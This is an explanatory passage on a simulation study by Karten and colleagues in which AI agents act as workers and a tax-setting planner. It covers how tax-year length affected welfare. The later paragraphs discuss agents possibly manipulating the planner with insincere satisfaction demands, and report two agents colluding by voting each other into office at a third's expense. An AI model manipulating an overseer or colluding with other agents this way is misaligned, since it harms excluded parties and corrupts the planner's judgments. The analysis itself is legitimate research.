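Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year and compared the resulting welfare with their estimate of the optimum. The number of tax years below is calculated from their figures.

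| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Number of tax years | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Workers needed up to 120 steps to adjust their hours after a tax change. With a year of 8 steps, the planner judged each tax schedule before workers had properly responded to it. The runs with short years were also shorter overall, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since the planner had about as many chances to revise the taxes as in the longer runs. With years of 256 steps, the planner had the fewest chances and still reached 90%.

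Slow updates help here because they give the planner better information about workers who respond honestly. They can also discourage patient agents from holding out, but Karten and colleagues report no test of whether workers tried to manipulate the planner. In principle the workers had a reason to try, because their stated goal was total utility over the whole run, which depends partly on future taxes. But their prompts told them how their last change in hours had affected their utility, which encourages them to adapt to the current taxes. A single worker among 100 would also have little influence, since the planner sees only the overall distribution of incomes and utilities.

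A strategic worker could manipulate the planner more easily in one version of the simulation, where each worker also judges whether it is satisfied with its taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers the utility that the planner tries to raise. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied if it keeps at least 65% of each additional dollar. If it insisted on 80%, the planner would have a reason to lower the entrepreneur's tax rate and no way to tell whether the demand was sincere.

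Exploitation did appear when Karten and colleagues let the workers elect the planner from among themselves. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and kept their utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. The two controlled who set the planner's policy, so they did not need to find an error in it. In CoopEval, one of three agents choosing a mediator could also be outvoted, but that agent could refuse to commit, whereas the third worker still had to pay the tax.
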